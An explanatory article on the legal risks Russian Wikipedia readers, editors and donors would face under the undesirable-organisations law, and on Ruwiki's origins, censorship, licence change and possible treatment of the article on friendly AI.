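Russia introduced the law on undesirable organisations in 2015 and has since applied it to hundreds of foreign charities, news outlets and universities. If prosecutors designated the Wikimedia Foundation undesirable, it could no longer open offices, run programmes or distribute material in Russia, including online. The authorities would also block its websites, according to guidance from the human rights group OVD-Info, as summarised by Novaya Gazeta Europe. The designation would probably bring the general block of Wikipedia that Russia has so far avoided.

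Someone in Moscow who read the article on friendly AI through a VPN would still not be breaking this law. Sending a friend the link or a screenshot would be riskier, because prosecutors can treat either as distributing an undesirable organisation's material.

Editors would face a greater danger, because the authorities could treat volunteering for the foundation, or publishing texts on its site, as participation in its activities. According to Meduza, citing the Russian news outlet Ostorozhno, Novosti, editors could be fined at first and criminally prosecuted later. Russians living abroad would also be at risk. A charge of organising the foundation's activities could bring up to six years in prison, though it is unclear whether prosecutors would apply it to Wikipedia's administrators, who are also volunteers.

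Donors would have the least room for argument, because giving money to the foundation would carry a sentence of up to five years even if the donor had little interest in Russian politics.

The fines depend on what an article contains, but the offence of participation depends on which organisation a person works with. An editor who had only corrected a definition of alignment could therefore, in principle, face the same charge as someone who wrote about Bucha. Prosecutors might not pursue such an editor. They could start from the public revision histories, but they would still have to identify the person behind the account.

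Mediazona lists Stanford and Yale among the organisations on the register and says that people can face fines or prison for sharing links to a designated group. An editor in Russia who links to a Stanford paper on AI might therefore already be taking a risk, whatever happens to Wikimedia. A footnote without a link would probably be safer but harder for readers to check.

The Russian authorities labelled Wikimedia RU and its head, Stanislav Kozlovsky, "foreign agents", a status that imposes heavy legal restrictions. Wikimedia RU, a Russian non-profit that supported Wikipedia's volunteers, closed, but the volunteers went on writing articles. In neighbouring Belarus, security officers detained the Wikipedia editor Mark Bernstein in March 2022 after people online accused him of breaking Russia's law on "fake news" about the war.

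### Ruwiki

Readers who can't reach Wikipedia can legally use Ruwiki, a Russian substitute. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, was the long-time director of Wikimedia RU. He announced the project on 24 May 2023 and lost his post over it. Kozlovsky, who succeeded him, said anyone was free to reuse Wikipedia's content, but objected that Medeyko had used his position to prepare a rival in secret for several years.

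Ruwiki launched in a test version on 24 June 2023 and in full on 15 January 2024. It started as a copy of Russian Wikipedia's articles, excluding some that conflicted with the government's official line. Medeyko says Ruwiki complies with Russian law but is independent of the government. He has not named its investors.

Outsiders could not edit Ruwiki at first, but in August 2023 it opened registration to everyone. From 1 January 2026 it accepted edits only from people who had verified their identity, and on 22 March 2026 it ended free editing. An AI researcher who found a mistake in a Ruwiki article could then no longer correct it directly, as they could on Wikipedia. Most edits take place during working hours on weekdays, which suggests that paid staff do much of the work.

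Ruwiki's best-known departures from Wikipedia concern Russian politics and the war. In July 2023 it had no article on the Bucha massacre, and its article on the invasion of Ukraine used the term "military operation". It has also greatly shortened its articles on human rights, freedom of speech and censorship in Russia. In 2024 its article on Kherson mentioned neither the fighting for the city in 2022 nor the Russian shelling after Ukraine retook it.

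Some of the changes affect less obvious subjects. Ruwiki's article on the 2019 landing of a passenger jet in a cornfield near Moscow leaves out aviation experts' later criticism of the crew, who received medals from Putin. Ruwiki also tends to replace independent Russian and Ukrainian news sources with state media and official websites. An article on friendly AI that relied on English-language books and papers would probably lose little from this, but one that cited independent Russian journalism might lose references.

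Mediazona considers the government's attempts to replace Wikipedia largely unsuccessful, but Ruwiki can reach some readers without being popular. In December 2025, for example, it became available in Sferum, an educational service inside the Russian messaging app Max. If Wikipedia became inaccessible on ordinary Russian connections, students might find Ruwiki's account of AI safety before Wikipedia's.

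### The licence change

Ruwiki also stopped using its Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence on 22 March 2026, the day it ended free editing. The licence lets anyone copy and change a text, even for profit, if they credit the source and publish any adapted version under the same or compatible terms.

The change shouldn't remove those conditions from articles Ruwiki copied from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers still own the copyright in what they wrote, and Ruwiki can use their text only under the licence they chose. A copied article on friendly AI would still have to credit them and remain open to reuse, even after Ruwiki's staff had revised it.

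Ruwiki can set its own terms for articles it writes from scratch, so Wikipedia's editors can no longer assume they may copy them. If Ruwiki produced a good new article on alignment, Wikipedia's editors might have to write their own version.

### The friendly AI article on Ruwiki

It is not known whether Ruwiki carries «Дружественный искусственный интеллект», or how its text compares with Wikipedia's. If the article existed in Russian Wikipedia when Ruwiki made its copy, Ruwiki probably copied it too, because the founders had no obvious reason to leave it out, but it may have been removed since.

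A technical article could have changed on Ruwiki without any political motive. In October 2024 Ruwiki incorporated material from the *Great Russian Encyclopedia*, a reference work written by specialists. The same month it added a feature that uses YandexGPT, a Russian language model, to answer readers' questions from Ruwiki's articles. In 2025 it began using AI to write new articles and update old ones. Such an update might have added a more recent source to the friendly AI article, or introduced an error that no volunteer was there to notice.

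Anyone comparing the two texts should start with the Wikipedia version from when Ruwiki copied it, in or before June 2023. Wikipedia's editors may have rewritten their article since then, so a passage that now appears only on Ruwiki could be old Wikipedia text. Such a passage would help to date the Russian article, much as the archived copies do for the English one. Ruwiki's edit history may be less useful, because in April 2024 it lacked the tool for comparing any two versions of a page. A researcher might have to save the texts and compare them separately.
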